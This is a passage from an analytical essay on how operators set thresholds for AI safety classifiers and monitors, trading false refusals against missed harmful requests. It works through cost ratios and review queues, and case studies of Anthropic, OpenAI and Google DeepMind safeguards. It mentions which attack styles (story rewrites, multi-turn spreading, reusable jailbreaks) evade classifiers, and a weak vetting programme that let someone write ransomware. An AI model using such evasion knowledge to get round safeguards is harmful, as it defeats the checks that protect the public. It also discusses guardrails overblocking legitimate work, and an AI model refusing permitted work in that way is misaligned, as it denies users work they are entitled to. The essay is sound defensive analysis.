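Even with a common scale, someone has to decide who assigns the scores. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, objects that AI companies assess outside researchers' findings privately and have an incentive to understate their severity. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several of these companies, and reports that they listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are. An operator who uses severity scores to test a threshold should therefore get at least some of them from people who don't answer to the product team.

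### What vivid cases leave out

The list of cases is the weakest part of the scenario method, because people think of bioterrorists and desperate nurses but overlook the student whose chemistry homework the guardrail refuses. In the example, questions like the nurse's account for only 400 of the 10,000 false positives a day at the strict threshold. An operator can correct for this by reading a random sample of flagged requests, sorting them into groups and adding a case for each of the largest groups.

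Detail makes a story more convincing than it should be. In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone. An account of a novice who buys equipment, gets 50 answers from a model and releases a pathogen could mislead a safety team in the same way.

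Scenarios seem more useful for imagining what could happen than for estimating how likely it is. Philip Tetlock reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that when experts worked through detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave to competing outcomes could add up to well over 100%. But experiments by Paul Schoemaker (1993) suggest that scenarios can make people less overconfident by widening the ranges they give for uncertain quantities.

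The procedure avoids probabilities, but it then has no way to weigh one case against another. A thousand questions a day from nurses and 20 novices a year get one row each, and a threshold that fails either row is rejected. Each new case can rule out more thresholds, so a long enough list will probably rule out all of them. An operator who then drops a case or relaxes a limit is making the same tradeoff as one who sets a cost ratio, but less openly.

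Scenarios also rarely determine an exact threshold. Real classifiers offer many settings between the middle and strict ones, and several of these would refuse fewer than one in ten of the nurse's questions. The operator still needs a cost ratio, an error budget or some other rule to choose among them.

Defenders of the method can accept all this and reply that its main use is to find out what a cost estimate is missing. Someone asked to estimate the cost of a missed bioweapon request may not know where to begin. The novice case breaks the question into smaller ones, such as how many answers a novice needs, how long they keep trying after a refusal and whether another model would help them. Red-teamers can measure how long it takes to get 50 answers, and an operator can check in an afternoon whether a rival model answers the same requests. It is much harder to find out how long a real attacker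 would persist. In the example, if half the remaining novices gave up every 15 days instead of every 30, the middle threshold would add about one death a year instead of 13 and would meet the risk limit without any bans.

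## Using more than one threshold and more than one response

In the novice case, banning accounts that collected many flags met a risk limit that the middle threshold couldn't meet alone. Before that, a flag had nearly always meant a refusal. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's free classifiers, suggests using a flag to filter the content, send the request for review or act on the account behind it. Each response burdens harmless users and prevents harm to a different degree, so each has its own best threshold.

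### Milder responses

Suppose a response places a fraction g of the burden of a refusal on a harmless user, and prevents a fraction s of the harm when the request is harmful. Using this response instead of refusing multiplies every break-even ratio by g / s.

Suppose a warning is a twentieth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal and deters one harmful user in five. Then g / s is 0.25, and the break-even ratio between the middle and strict thresholds falls from 6,000 to 1,500. A strict threshold can therefore make sense if the response is weak. But the warning still leaves four-fifths of the harm, so the operator should warn at moderate scores and refuse at high ones. If R is 1,000, warning is best when the chance of harm is between about 0.025% and 0.12%, and refusing is best above that.

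A fallback to a less capable model, which Anthropic uses for Claude Fable 5, can stop much more harm than a warning. If the weaker model is no use to an attacker, s is 1, and the fallback is better than a refusal at every score, provided harmless users prefer it to a refusal. Suppose instead that the fallback burdens harmless users 30% as much as a refusal but lets through 5% of the harm. With R at 1,000, refusing becomes better once the chance of harm passes about 1.4%. The fallback still burdens harmless users because a virologist who gets a worse answer, for example, may have to redo the work or may not notice that the answer is worse.

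Delays hinder people who need many answers more than people who need one. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT now interrupts attempts to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with a warning that explains the consequences and directs the person to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

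A 24-hour pause after every flag would stretch the novice's 25 days at the middle threshold to about 200, unless the novice opened more accounts. But the security engineer, whom that threshold blocks once every two working days, would lose a third of their working time. The pause makes more sense for a harm like CSAM, where few people have an innocent reason to keep setting off the classifier.

### Combining two classifiers

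An operator can also send a flagged item to a stronger classifier, as Anthropic does in its two-stage guardrail. The system then refuses only what both classifiers flag, which reduces false positives but lets through anything that either one misses. If either classifier can block an item alone, the system has fewer misses but more false positives.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes an image generator with two safety layers, one that reads the prompt and one that checks the images. In a test on 685 images that broke OpenAI's rules, the prompt layer caught 77.2%, the image layer caught 87.3%, and at least one of them caught 96.1%. If their misses had been independent, the combined figure would have been 97.1%, so their misses overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. Blocking an image only when both layers flagged it would have caught 68.5%. OpenAI designed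 the prompts to produce forbidden images, so this test doesn't measure how many harmless requests the layers block between them.

### Chow's reject option

A person usually gives the most accurate second opinion, but people are expensive. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, described the best rule for when a machine should decline to decide. In this literature, "reject" means handing an item to someone else, not refusing a request.

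Suppose a false positive costs 1, a review costs 0.2 and the reviewer is always right. For a request with probability p of being harmful, the average costs are:

- pass: p × R
- review: 0.2
- refuse: 1 − p

Review is better than passing if the chance of harm, p, is above 0.2 / R, and better than refusing if p is below 1 − 0.2. With R at 1,000, review is therefore best when p is between 0.02% and 80%. Without reviewers, the operator would refuse everything with p above 0.1%.

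*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for errors that are equally bad. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the rule sends a request to review when its probability of being harmful is between 20% and 80%. Raising R, the cost of a miss relative to a wrong refusal, from 1 to 1,000 divides the lower limit by 1,000 but doesn't change the upper one, because refusing a harmful request and reviewing it accurately both stop the harm. The upper limit therefore depends only on the cost of a review relative to a wrong refusal, which an operator has a much better chance of estimating.

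In the running example, the guardrail would hardly ever reach the upper limit. Only 4.8% of the requests flagged at the lenient threshold are harmful, so unless the highest scores are far more reliable, people should review every flagged request and the guardrail should refuse none automatically. Reviewing flagged requests instead of refusing them also cuts each break-even ratio to about a fifth of its value.

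| Choice between | Break-even R if flags are refused | Break-even R if flags are reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail off and lenient | 20 | 4 |
| Lenient and middle | 300 | 60 |
| Middle and strict | 6,000 | 1,200 |

An operator who could only place R between 1,000 and 50,000 had no clear choice between the middle and strict thresholds. With accurate review, the strict threshold is best over nearly all of that range, and at an R of 1,000 its cost is only about 14% higher than the middle one's. But it produces about 10,000 flags a day, which would take 100 people to review if each read 100 a day.

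The cost of a review also has to include the user's wait and loss of privacy. For someone who would rather have a request refused than have a stranger read it, that cost is above 1, so review is never the best response.

### Letting review capacity set the lower limit

Because R affects only the lower limit, an operator who can't estimate R can have reviewers start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends tools that support this, including a Google classifier that gives images a higher review priority the more likely they are to be abusive. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a more formal version, which caps the share of each class that the system may hand over. For a guardrail, the cap on harmless requests is almost the same as a cap on the reviewers' workload.

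Ten reviewers could just about keep up with the middle threshold, which, by the table above, is the right one if R is between 60 and 1,200. An operator who thinks a miss is bad enough to put R above 1,200 should hire more reviewers or find a cheaper way to check flags.

This method works only if the operator can accept letting unread requests through. With a monitor, the operator usually has to, because the action has already happened. A guardrail could refuse unread requests instead, but the operator would then have to decide which ones are dangerous enough to refuse, and that decision again depends on R.

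### When reviewers make mistakes

The fixed upper limit also depends on reviewers who never miss anything. If they miss a share m of harmful items but never block a harmless one, reviewing costs 0.2 + p × m × R on average, and the upper limit becomes:

0.8 / (1 + m × R)

The table shows the probability of harm above which the operator should refuse without a review.

| Share of harmful items that reviewers miss | R = 100 | R = 1,000 | R = 10,000 |
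|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 73% | 40% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 40% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Even with very good reviewers, the choice between refusing a request and reviewing it depends on the unknown cost. If R is 1,000 and reviewers miss 5% of harmful requests, the operator in the running example should refuse the 105 requests a day above the lenient threshold, because 4.8% of them are harmful, and send the 903 between the lenient and middle thresholds to reviewers. The 5% miss rate hardly changes the lower limit.

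Measuring m precisely enough is hard. The operator can mix known harmful items into the queue and count how many the reviewers pass. But even if the reviewers catch all of 300 such items, m is only known to be below about 1%, by the rule of three. At an R of 10,000, the upper limit could still be anywhere from 0.8% to 80%.

Reviewers are also likely to miss a larger share of harmful requests as their workload grows. About one request in 126 is harmful at the middle threshold, compared with about one in 1,050 at the strict threshold, where reviewers have ten times as much to read. Suppose they miss 2% of harmful requests at the middle threshold and stop 7.8 a day. If boredom and haste raise their miss rate above about 17% at the strict threshold, they will stop fewer harmful requests there than at the middle one.

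The classifier's probabilities can also be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best tradeoff, and proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. *Abstaining Classification* says exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice and favours choosing two points on the ROC curve by their total cost. The running example's calculations also rely on measured error rates.

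### OpenAI's classifier for abusive images

In November, OpenAI (2026) released an image classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), with a model card describing how it works and performs. Companies already use digital fingerprints to find copies of known abusive images, but new images have no fingerprint on file, so a classifier has to estimate how likely they are to be abusive. The tool is free to approved organisations. To be approved, an organisation needs a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (ROOST, *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026). ROOST makes free review software that works with the classifier.

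OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded, and estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. When two tools miss about the same number of abusive images, the one that flags fewer images is better at every value of R, so nobody has to decide how bad a missed image is to choose between them.

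On these figures, precision, the share of flags that are correct, would nearly double. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, raising precision from 10% to 19%. This matches OpenAI's estimate that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Reviewers would see far fewer harmless images but just as many abusive ones, so the time saved may do little to reduce the distress of the job.

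Two early users of the classifier reported figures that are not directly comparable. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The first figure covers only the highest scores, and the second counts bans instead of confirmed images. The companies may also receive abusive material at different rates, and a smaller share of the same classifier's flags are correct where abuse is rarer. An organisation planning how many reviewers it needs should therefore measure precision on a sample of its own uploads.

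### Unequal protection at a single threshold

The model card also breaks down detection by race. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The signal therefore missed abusive images tagged as Black two and a half to four times as often. An overall detection rate can hide this gap. If one abusive image in ten were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, it would catch about 85% overall.

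Detection rates alone don't explain the gap. The classifier may score these images too low but still rank most abusive ones above harmless ones, in which case a lower threshold for this group would catch many more abusive images with few extra false positives. Or it may be worse at telling abusive images from harmless ones in this group, in which case a lower threshold would mostly add false positives until OpenAI improved the model. Comparing the two groups' ROC curves would show which is true.

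A separate threshold for each group would require software to guess the race of every child in every image, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance in any biological sense. An organisation could instead use a stricter threshold for everyone. If it is switching from OpenAI's old tool, it could use the time its reviewers save to handle the extra work. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* suggests sending the kinds of image that a classifier handles badly to human reviewers. For this classifier, those include images of the youngest children, which ROOST mentions as another weak point.

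These remedies can conflict with minimising the total harm from errors. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, using the same probability cutoff for everyone minimises that harm but misses more cases in any group for which the classifier has weaker evidence. Someone who believes that every child is owed equal protection could instead cap each group's miss rate and accept more reviews.

### Verified access for professionals

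Operators can reasonably use different thresholds for different users if they know something relevant about those users. Suppose security professionals send 60% of the harmless requests that the guardrail flags at each threshold. Suppose also that they all verify their identities, and that verified accounts send only 1% of the harmful requests. If R is 5,000, the best single threshold is the middle one, but the operator can do better by using the lenient threshold for verified users and the strict one for everybody else.

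| Per day | Middle threshold for everyone | Lenient if verified, strict if not |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, verified users | 600 | 60 |
| Harmless requests refused, other users | 400 | 4,000 |
| Misses | 2 | 0.5 |
| Total cost at R = 5,000 | 11,000 | about 6,800 |

The gain depends on keeping attackers out of the programme, and there is some reason to doubt that vetting would do this. Graham Helton found Anthropic's vetting weak and could write ransomware once verified. If verified accounts sent 10% of the harmful requests instead of 1%, the middle threshold would be best for those accounts. Verification would still lower the total cost, to about 7,900.

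Verification makes things worse for harmless users who can't or won't verify, because the guardrail now refuses ten times as many of their requests. They might be students, self-taught researchers without an employer to vouch for them, or people with good reasons to stay anonymous. The total is still lower with their refusals included, but they get little of the benefit. Sending their flagged requests to a weaker fallback model would reduce the harm to them, but it would also give attackers whatever help that model provides.

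## How developers and researchers choose thresholds in practice

Most published thresholds come from a default setting or a standard formula, and few come from a stated cost ratio or a set of worked scenarios. Each default or formula still implies that some number of false positives is as bad as one miss, and an operator who copies the method adopts that ratio, usually without realizing it.

### The 0.5 default and the F1 score

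Many guard models flag an item when its score passes 0.5. Tasawong and colleagues tested this default on their Southeast Asian benchmark. For two models trained for safety work, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, so testing them at 0.5 understated their performance. A general-purpose model prompted to act as a safeguard tended to flag too much, and changing its threshold made little difference.

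The same tests included "sensitive" items, on which the human labellers had disagreed. All three models scored most of these items as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so an operator who sent items with middling scores to reviewers would send few of the cases that people disagree about.

The F1 result shows that 0.5 has no special standing, but it doesn't make 0.1 the right threshold, because F1 contains a cost ratio of its own. The score is:

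F1 = 2 × harmful items caught / (items flagged + all harmful items)

Suppose the operator flags one more item, which has a probability p of being harmful. On average this adds 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The cost-ratio rule flags an item if p is above 1 / (1 + R). Maximising F1 is therefore the same as using:

R = 2 / (best F1) − 1

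R is about 1.2 when the best F1 is 0.9, but 9 when the best F1 is 0.2. A better classifier gets a lower R, even though improving a classifier doesn't make a missed attack less harmful. Hand objected to the area under the ROC curve for much the same reason.

F1 also depends on how much of the test set is harmful. The table gives the running example's scores on live traffic and on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign items. The last column is the Youden index, another common measure.

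| Threshold | F1 on live traffic | F1 on a balanced test set | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.002 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Middle | 0.016 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Lenient | 0.087 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

On live traffic, F1 is highest at the lenient threshold and implies an R of 22. On the balanced set, the same classifier with the same error rates has its highest F1 at the strict threshold, and R is about 1.06. But the balanced set has one benign request for every harmful one, while live traffic has 99,999, so an operator who used the strict threshold on live traffic would be acting as if R were about 106,000. Large parts of the Southeast Asian benchmark are also balanced, so a threshold of 0.1 could be far too strict for a service with very little misuse.

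Some researchers choose a threshold with a formula that gives more weight to one kind of error. In *AlignTree*, Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026) describe a classifier that uses a language model's activations to detect and block harmful prompts. They chose its threshold with F-beta, a version of F1 with an adjustable weight, β. A β below 1 gives more weight to flagging only harmful prompts than to catching all of them. They set β to 0.2 to avoid excessive refusals, and the resulting threshold for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.88.

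For F-beta, the implied R is (1 + β²) / (best score) − 1. If the best score were 0.95, R would be about 0.09 on the validation set, so a false positive would count more than ten times as much as a miss. But if half of that set were harmful, the same threshold would imply an R of about 9,500 on the running example's traffic. That is high enough to favour the strict threshold, so a developer who set out to avoid refusals could still end up with a great many.

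### The Youden index and zero-miss thresholds

The statistician W. J. Youden proposed his index in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is the share of harmful items caught minus the false positive rate. Unlike F1, it doesn't change with the share of harmful items in the test set. Anyone who maximises it treats one percentage point of misses as being as bad as one percentage point of false positives. This implies a value of R, though people who use the index seldom mention one. In the running example, one point of misses is a tenth of a request a day and one point of false positives is about 10,000 requests a day, so R is about 100,000. At the 8.1% prevalence in *StepShield*, R would be about 11.

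Kezins and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 benign items to choose thresholds for their three toxicity classifiers in two ways. The threshold they called optimal maximised the Youden index. The one they called pessimistic was the lowest score that any of the harmful items received, so the classifier missed none of them.

| Classifier built on | Rule | Threshold | Miss rate | False positive rate |
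|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Youden | 0.48 | 14% | 6% |
| BERT | Zero-miss | 0.13 | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | Youden | 0.37 | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | Zero-miss | 0.15 | 0% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.80 | 0% | 3% |

A zero-miss threshold puts no limit on how many benign items the operator may flag to catch the last harmful one. With BERT's error rates and the running example's traffic, an operator who moved from the Youden threshold to the zero-miss one would refuse about 380,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one caught. Some people would accept that to catch a request about a weapon that could kill millions, but few would accept it to catch toxic text.

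A threshold that misses no harmful items in a test set can also still miss some in use. By the rule of three, a classifier that misses none of 100 harmful items could still miss up to 3% of them in use. In a larger set of 10,000 harmful items that Kezins and colleagues had, all three classifiers gave some items scores between 0.002 and 0.070, below both of their thresholds. To miss none of that set, the Llama classifier's threshold would have to drop from 0.80 to 0.07 or lower. Adding examples can only lower a zero-miss threshold, and one mislabelled item can lower it almost to zero.

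A target miss rate is less fragile because it allows for a few odd items. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) gives an example from research on AI systems that might interfere with the sensors people use to check the systems' work. The researchers aimed to miss 5% of the cases where the measurements looked good but were fake. They had no labels for these cases, so they assumed that the scores came from two overlapping bell curves, one for fake results and one for real ones, and used the curves to set the threshold. The true miss rates of two detectors were 3.8% and 3.5%. The researchers warn that real data may be harder, since the scores might form several clusters instead of two. Operators have even more reason to doubt the curves when an attacker is trying to look harmless.

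Other developers set an error budget for false positives instead, as Anthropic does with its 0.1% target.

### Google DeepMind's weighted errors

Google DeepMind has published one of the fullest accounts of how a developer chose a threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave each kind of error a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of the error rates. The weights were 5 for a miss rate, 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary requests, and 2 for the false positive rate on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

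They chose the threshold on only two sets of data, ordinary short requests and short attacks. In effect, they minimised:

5 × miss rate + 50 × false positive rate

The weights apply to error rates, so giving the false positive rate ten times the weight of the miss rate does not make one false positive ten times as bad as one miss. In the running example, one percentage point of false positives covers about 100,000 times as many requests as one percentage point of misses. The weights therefore make each miss as bad as about 10,000 false positives, and the formula picks the strict threshold. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same weights would imply an R of about 100.

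Kramár and colleagues explain that attacks are very rare and that flagging an occasional hard negative is acceptable, but that they almost never want to flag an ordinary request. They first gave misses a weight of 1, which would imply an R of about 2,000 in the running example and favour the middle threshold. They raised the weight to 5 after seeing "extremely high false negative rates". The table shows the results for the design they selected. Part of the difference may be due to chance in training, because they also used the weighted score to choose among 100 training runs.

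| Test data | Error | Miss weight of 1 | Miss weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False positive | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary requests with very long texts | False positive | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Harmless security questions | False positive | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations | False positive | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks hidden in very long texts | Miss | 10.0% | 3.0% |
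| Attacks spread over a conversation | Miss | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | Miss | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Miss | 69.6% | 42.5% |

Because both error rates are published, a reader can work out when the change was worth making. On the running example's traffic, it would add about 4,900 refusals of ordinary requests a day. If attackers sent short, plain requests, it would stop about 0.8 more of them a day, so the change would be worthwhile only if R were above about 6,000. This break-even ratio falls to about 1,800 if attackers disguise their requests as stories and rises to about 9,300 if they rely on known jailbreaks. Choosing between the two weightings therefore requires some view of how attackers behave.

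Raising a weight because the results look bad is a reasonable way to discover what one cares about. But the weights then come partly from a judgement about acceptable misses, so they can't independently justify the threshold. Kramár and colleagues disclose the change and publish both sets of results. They also tried hard limits on the false positive rate but dropped them as too confusing, because the score jumped whenever a probe crossed a limit.

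The weight of 2 for hard negatives is harder to interpret because it combines how common these questions are with how much a refusal matters. Suppose there is one harmless security question for every 25 ordinary requests. Weights of 2 and 50 then make refusing a security engineer count the same as refusing anyone else. If there is only one for every 100, refusing the engineer counts four times as much. This weight affected only the final comparison between classifiers. The data used to choose the threshold contained no hard negatives, so the choice did not take into account the people most likely to suffer false positives.

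Some classifiers have no numerical threshold to adjust. Kramár and colleagues also asked Gemini models whether a request was an attack, yes or no, and tried nine versions of the question. Some wordings caught more attacks than the original and others raised fewer false alarms, but none did both, so changing the wording had an effect similar to moving a threshold. An operator who edits such a prompt may unknowingly change how much weight missed attacks get relative to false alarms, and should measure both error rates again afterwards.

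The researchers report that their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The thresholds in the paper are research settings, and production thresholds may differ.

### Levels for customers to choose

A company that sells a guardrail to other businesses can let them choose the threshold. Tasawong and colleagues note that commercial services often return a level, such as low, medium or high, or a whole number from 0 to 7, instead of a probability. The customer decides which level triggers a block. This makes sense in principle, since the consequences of errors are very different for a children's game and a security firm, and each knows its users better than the vendor does.

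However, a customer can't tell from a label like "medium" how many harmless requests would be refused by blocking at that level. Three levels also allow only four policies, including never blocking anything, and the best operating point may lie between two of them. A customer can find the error rates by running the service on its own traffic and on a set of harmful examples. Without that test, choosing "medium" because it sounds moderate has no better basis than keeping a default of 0.5.

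Independent tests help customers choose a product but not a threshold level. Tasawong and colleagues compared several products on general prompts, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure averages the share of flags that are correct over every possible threshold. Random guessing would score about 50 out of 100 on their balanced test set.

| Product | English | Southeast Asian languages |
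|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 |
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 | 84.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 |

Products that return only a few levels are at some disadvantage here, because they can't rank two items within the same level. The newer Llama Guard did worse than the older one, especially in languages other than English, so a customer's old threshold may not work as well after an upgrade.

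An older Google guide for developers recommends measuring F1, precision, the share of harmful items caught and the area under the ROC curve, then moving the threshold to find an "ideal balance" between safety and over-filtering. It also recommends reading through the classifier's mistakes, and warns that over-filtering can also cause harm. The advice is sensible, but it gives no rule for recognising the ideal balance, so two developers could follow every step and choose thresholds that imply very different cost ratios.

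### OpenAI's biology and cyber monitors

OpenAI builds its own misuse monitors and sets their thresholds. Its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes a fast classifier that passes conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower model trained to reason about safety. The second model blocks any answer it judges to be in a high-risk category. For some higher-risk uses, classifiers that read the model's activations can also pause an answer during another check.

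The card gives the share of high-risk cases that the whole system caught.

| | Overall | Prompts | Generated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

OpenAI deliberately made this test difficult by combining borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in use. The miss rates of about 5% and 19% are therefore not estimates for live traffic, where attacks might be cruder or more skilful. If "overall" means that the system flagged either the prompt or the answer, checking prompts added less than one percentage point to the cybersecurity figure, and the two checks missed nearly the same cases.

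The card's section on monitor performance gives no false positive rate and no reason for the threshold. Without the false positive rate, nobody outside the company can work out the implied cost ratio. The running example's strict threshold catches 95% of harmful requests, almost the same share as the biology monitor, and refuses 10,000 harmless requests a day. A much better classifier could catch 95% and refuse 100 harmless requests a day. This table would look the same for both systems, even though they would be right for very different values of R.

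A catch rate on a fixed test also doesn't measure resistance to a persistent attacker. The UK AI Security Institute, which had unusually detailed access to the system, found reusable cyber jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more like them.

OpenAI has since published system cards for newer models, listed on its *Deployment safety* page. One of them, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes an outside test that measured both kinds of error. For the test, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent requests to the model with its safeguards switched on.

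| | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

The newer system misses about half as many harmful requests and refuses nearly five times as many benign ones. If the running example's ten harmful requests a day all concerned biology, the change would stop about 1.7 more of them. If 1% of harmless traffic resembled SecureBio's benign requests and the rest were unaffected, the change would also refuse 370 more harmless requests a day, and the break-even R would be about 220. If all harmless traffic resembled them, the break-even R would be about 22,000. That assumption is surely wrong for a general chatbot, but it could be close for a service sold to biologists. These results cover the model's own refusals as well as the monitors, and count evasive answers as refusals, so they don't isolate the effect of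 any one threshold.

The same card describes a separate monitor that looks for misbehaviour by the model and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI calls the monitor's thresholds "conservative" and warns that it may still miss some misbehaviour. The warning suggests that "conservative" means strict here, but without an error rate, the word could also mean that the monitor interrupts people only when misbehaviour is very likely.

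### What false positives cost security professionals

OpenAI publishes some evidence of how much its cyber restrictions hinder legitimate users. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI concedes that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and offers vetted defenders access without these guardrails, called Daybreak Blue. The Astra card compares how often the model completed defensive tasks with and without this access. With it, the completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% for writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to show that a flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for authorised attack exercises.

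On these tasks, the ordinary restrictions stop most of what a professional might ask for. OpenAI deliberately restricts some work that could serve either attackers or defenders, so a block that the company intended may still delay the engineer by a day. A false positive rate that counted only departures from the policy would leave out such blocks. The comparison of completion rates includes them, so it is a better starting point for estimating R.

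For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model instead refuses a wider range of security requests. Different users therefore face different operating points, so no single pair of error rates describes the product.

### What outsiders can and can't work out

The three developers that publish the most detailed figures each report different measures. Google DeepMind gives false positive and false negative rates for research versions of its probes, and the formula it used to set their thresholds. Anthropic gives refusal rates on live traffic and counts of successful attacks by red-teamers. OpenAI gives catch rates for its text monitors on difficult cases and, for its classifier of child abuse images, a breakdown by race. These figures come from different data, so they can't show which company has the strictest or the best guardrail.

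The researchers report their figures in more detail than their reasons for choosing them. Kramár and colleagues explain why they weight one kind of error more heavily than the other, but not why a miss should get a weight of 5 instead of 3 or 20. Anthropic's researchers do not derive their 0.1% target from costs.

The companies may have better reasons than the ones they publish. The Astra card's account of safeguards is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI says it left out some details because they could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep examples of missed attacks secret, and perhaps the exact thresholds. There is less reason to withhold the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, because publishing it would help attackers very little and would let users judge how much harmless work the company is willing to block.

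## Revising a threshold after launch: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had to revise the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 several times after launch. It released the model in June 2026 with deliberately broad classifiers, withdrew it three days later after a government order, and brought it back with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. It has since reduced how often the model turns away harmless requests. Anthropic explained its revisions but published much less about how many harmful requests got through before and after each change.

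### A deliberately broad launch

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Fable has extra classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. At launch on 9 June, flagged requests in Anthropic's apps went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions, and admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

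The 5% figure isn't a false positive rate, because it includes correct flags and counts sessions instead of requests. It also averages over every topic, so the rate for biology could be very high.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the broad classifiers, the first of which was a possible catastrophe. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel biological weapon, but that this was "much less clear" than for earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result is worrying because it suggests that the scarcity of experts may be a weaker safeguard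 than before.

The second reason was speed. Anthropic chose wide coverage over precision to release the model sooner, and later estimated that waiting for better classifiers would have taken weeks or months. This is a good argument if the alternative was delay, because a biologist whose question fell back to Opus 4.8 got the model they would have been using anyway, and everyone else got Fable. The argument weakens as time passes, because Anthropic could have used that time to build a more precise classifier.

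### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this deliberate overblocking a "safety margin". The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

Any cost ratio above 1 produces such a margin. With an R of 1,000, the margin covers requests with a chance of harm between about 0.1% and 50%, since these are all more likely benign than not. With the figures used earlier for a fallback, the margin would start at about 0.03%. Anthropic hasn't published the chance of harm at the edge of its margin, so outsiders can't calculate the implied R.

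The margin has a second benefit, which the cost-ratio rule leaves out because it treats scores as fixed. If an attacker finds a wording that slightly lowers requests' scores, those just above the threshold get through, but these are mostly harmless, and the dangerous ones still score so high that the classifier blocks them. Anthropic believed that every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was minor in this way. A wide margin gives much less protection against a bypass that greatly lowers the scores of all harmful requests.

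### Early complaints and outside tests

Users soon found that the classifiers blocked some harmless requests. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* reported that Fable switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of almost every session for Mike Famulare, who studies disease at the Institute for Disease Modeling, even after he typed "Hello". Anthropic's classifiers also check files, saved memories and search results, which may explain why a disease researcher's greeting triggered the switch.

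*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a more systematic test. An unnamed tester sent Fable 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic benchmark, with 15 from each of eight subjects.

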